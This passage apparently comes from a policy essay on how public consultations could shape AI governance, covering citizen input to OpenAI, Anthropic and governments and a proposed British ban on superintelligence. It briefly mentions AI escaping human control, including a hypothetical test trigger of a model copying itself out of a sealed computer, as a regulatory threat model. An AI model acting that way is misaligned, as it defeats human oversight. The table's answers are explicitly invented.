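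The first row has little evidence behind it. The ten statements concerned risks such as AI agents taking over or developing survival instincts, and participants compared them with statements on topics ranging from copyright to hate speech. No exercise in the table required people to choose between safeguards against loss of control with stated prices.

The other rows show that ordinary people can complete the tasks and often take them seriously. But they are a poor guide to what the same people would say about catastrophe, because a rule about chatbots mostly affects their users, and the company can soon change it. The agents forum is probably the most relevant, because its participants wanted users to approve certain actions before they became final. But it is much easier for a person to approve a purchase than for a company to supervise hundreds of agents that write and run their own code.

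### What decision-makers did with the answers

Even good answers may not affect decisions. The clearest evidence of an effect is a decision-maker publicly stating what changed because of the answers, which rarely happens.

OpenAI agreed to be a "committed audience" for the 2023 wiki survey, which meant joining a round table with six of the participants and responding to the findings. The Collective Intelligence Project made six recommendations, none of them specifically about loss of control. In a two-paragraph reply, OpenAI agreed that overreliance on AI needed more thorough evaluation, and it pointed to work already under way on AI literacy and public input. The project had also recommended that OpenAI share data on how people use its models and show that it enforces its acceptable-use rules, but OpenAI made no specific promise to do either. In 2025 OpenAI published a large study of how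 people use ChatGPT, but it may well have done so for reasons unrelated to the recommendation.

OpenAI's collective alignment exercise had a clearer result. After comparing the public's rankings with its Model Spec in 2025, the company changed some passages of the spec but did not adopt every change the rankings pointed to.

When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it announced that their constitution included one principle from its work on the public constitution, on respect for disability rights. This is a small share of the 75 principles, though about half of the public's ideas overlapped with the constitution Anthropic already had. The effect can be traced because Anthropic changed a commercial product and said why.

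Governments have acted on citizens' answers, mostly on subjects other than AI risk. South Korea resumed construction of its reactors after participants in the deliberative poll favoured doing so. In 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and brought about 450 people together online to discuss fraudulent advertisements, some of which used AI to imitate celebrities. Participants supported making platforms verify advertisers' identities, and a law passed that July included this requirement. The government already wanted to stop the fraud, so the discussion may have made the law easier to pass without being the reason for it.

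Weinberg (2026) gives a much larger British example in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment. It says that AI tools processed input from over 100,000 people before the 2023 AI Safety Summit, and that the results contributed to the summit's declaration. Without a record from the British government, this should not count as a documented effect. The claim is also hard to reconcile with an open letter from the time, in which more than 100 organisations and experts called the summit a missed opportunity and said it had marginalised the people most affected by AI.

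Weinberg's proposal would make such claims easier to check. Organisers and independent auditors would compare participants' recommendations with later laws and decisions, and publish a record of which ones officials had used or discarded.

### The British call to ban superintelligence

The report on human rights gives British ministers a chance to try structured methods on frontier AI itself. It recommends banning several uses of AI, such as subliminal techniques and software that infers emotions. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the ban would also cover artificial general intelligence and superintelligence that risked "causing widespread and very serious harm, including the capacity to evade effective human control". The exact list would follow a public consultation.

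The Joint Committee on Human Rights' press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed* (2026), repeats the call for a consultation but does not mention superintelligence. Someone who read only the press release could easily think the public would be asked about little besides biometric data.

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, has also introduced the British bill to ban superintelligence, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted. According to Mondaq, the bill defines superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban,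 No 10 says no*).

Few people want AI that escapes human control, so a consultation that asked only whether to ban it would probably repeat the result for the off switch. Deciding where the ban should begin is harder. Officials have to recognise a forbidden system before anyone finishes building it, which means stopping some projects that would have turned out harmless. The bill would also monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could contribute to superintelligence, which might include chips and data centres that hospitals and universities also use.

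The table gives a question that each method could put to the British public, with an invented answer.

| Method | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Poll | Should Britain ban AI systems that could escape human control? | 85% say yes. |
| Open comment | Which useful systems would the bill's definition ban by mistake? | A security company shows that it would cover the company's tool for testing government computers. |
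| Referendum | Should the superintelligence bill become law? | 58% vote yes. |
| Quadratic voting | How would you spread 100 credits over bans on superintelligence, AI that builds its successor without human approval, emotion recognition, and live facial recognition? | The ban on unsupervised successors gets the most votes and the ban on emotion recognition the fewest. |
| Conjoint experiment | Would you prefer a ban that starts at a 1 in 1,000 risk of losing control and delays new medicines by a year, or one that starts at 1 in 100 and delays them by a month? | 55% choose the stricter ban, but fewer than half do if it delays medicines by more than 16 months. |
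| PVE | The regulator has £100 million. Which would you choose: model testing (£50 million), data centre inspections (£40 million), chip tracking (£30 million) or a whistleblower hotline (£10 million)? | The most common choice is testing, inspections and the hotline. |
| Reward for proposals | Which test result should trigger the ban, and who should confirm it? Ministers will answer the ten best proposals in writing. | "The AI Security Institute finds that the model can copy itself out of a sealed test computer." |
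| Deliberative poll | Should the ban cover only finished systems, or also training runs likely to produce one? | Support for including training runs rises from 48% to 61% among participants, and from 48% to 50% in the control group. |

Ministers could guess the answer without paying for a poll. The referendum would give the ban more authority than any survey could, but voters would have to accept the boundary the drafters chose. The security company's comment might stop the government from banning its own defences.

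The conjoint experiment would come closest to giving drafters the number they need, provided that respondents treat 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 as different risks, which organisers would have to test first. The winning proposal would also need an institution to carry it out. The AI Security Institute currently depends on companies' cooperation, but the committee wants the law to require developers of powerful models to submit new models to the institute, according to Mondaq's summary of the report. Without that requirement, the institute might never see the model that should trigger the ban.

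Members of a human rights committee might object that some of these matters should not be open to trade-offs. A majority could vote to give up a minority's protection from discrimination in return for cheaper services, and most of the methods in the table would record that choice if the organisers offered it. Parliament could avoid this by first writing the protected rights into law and then consulting only on how to draw their boundaries. Superintelligence would still be a difficult case, because a ban would protect everyone's right to life against a risk of disputed size but might deprive some people of a cure.

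Who runs the consultation would also matter. Sobel sponsors a ban and the government has already rejected his bill, so neither should write the briefing alone. Each could write a version for a random half of the participants. If both halves drew the boundary in the same place, ministers would find it hard to attribute the result to the briefing's wording.
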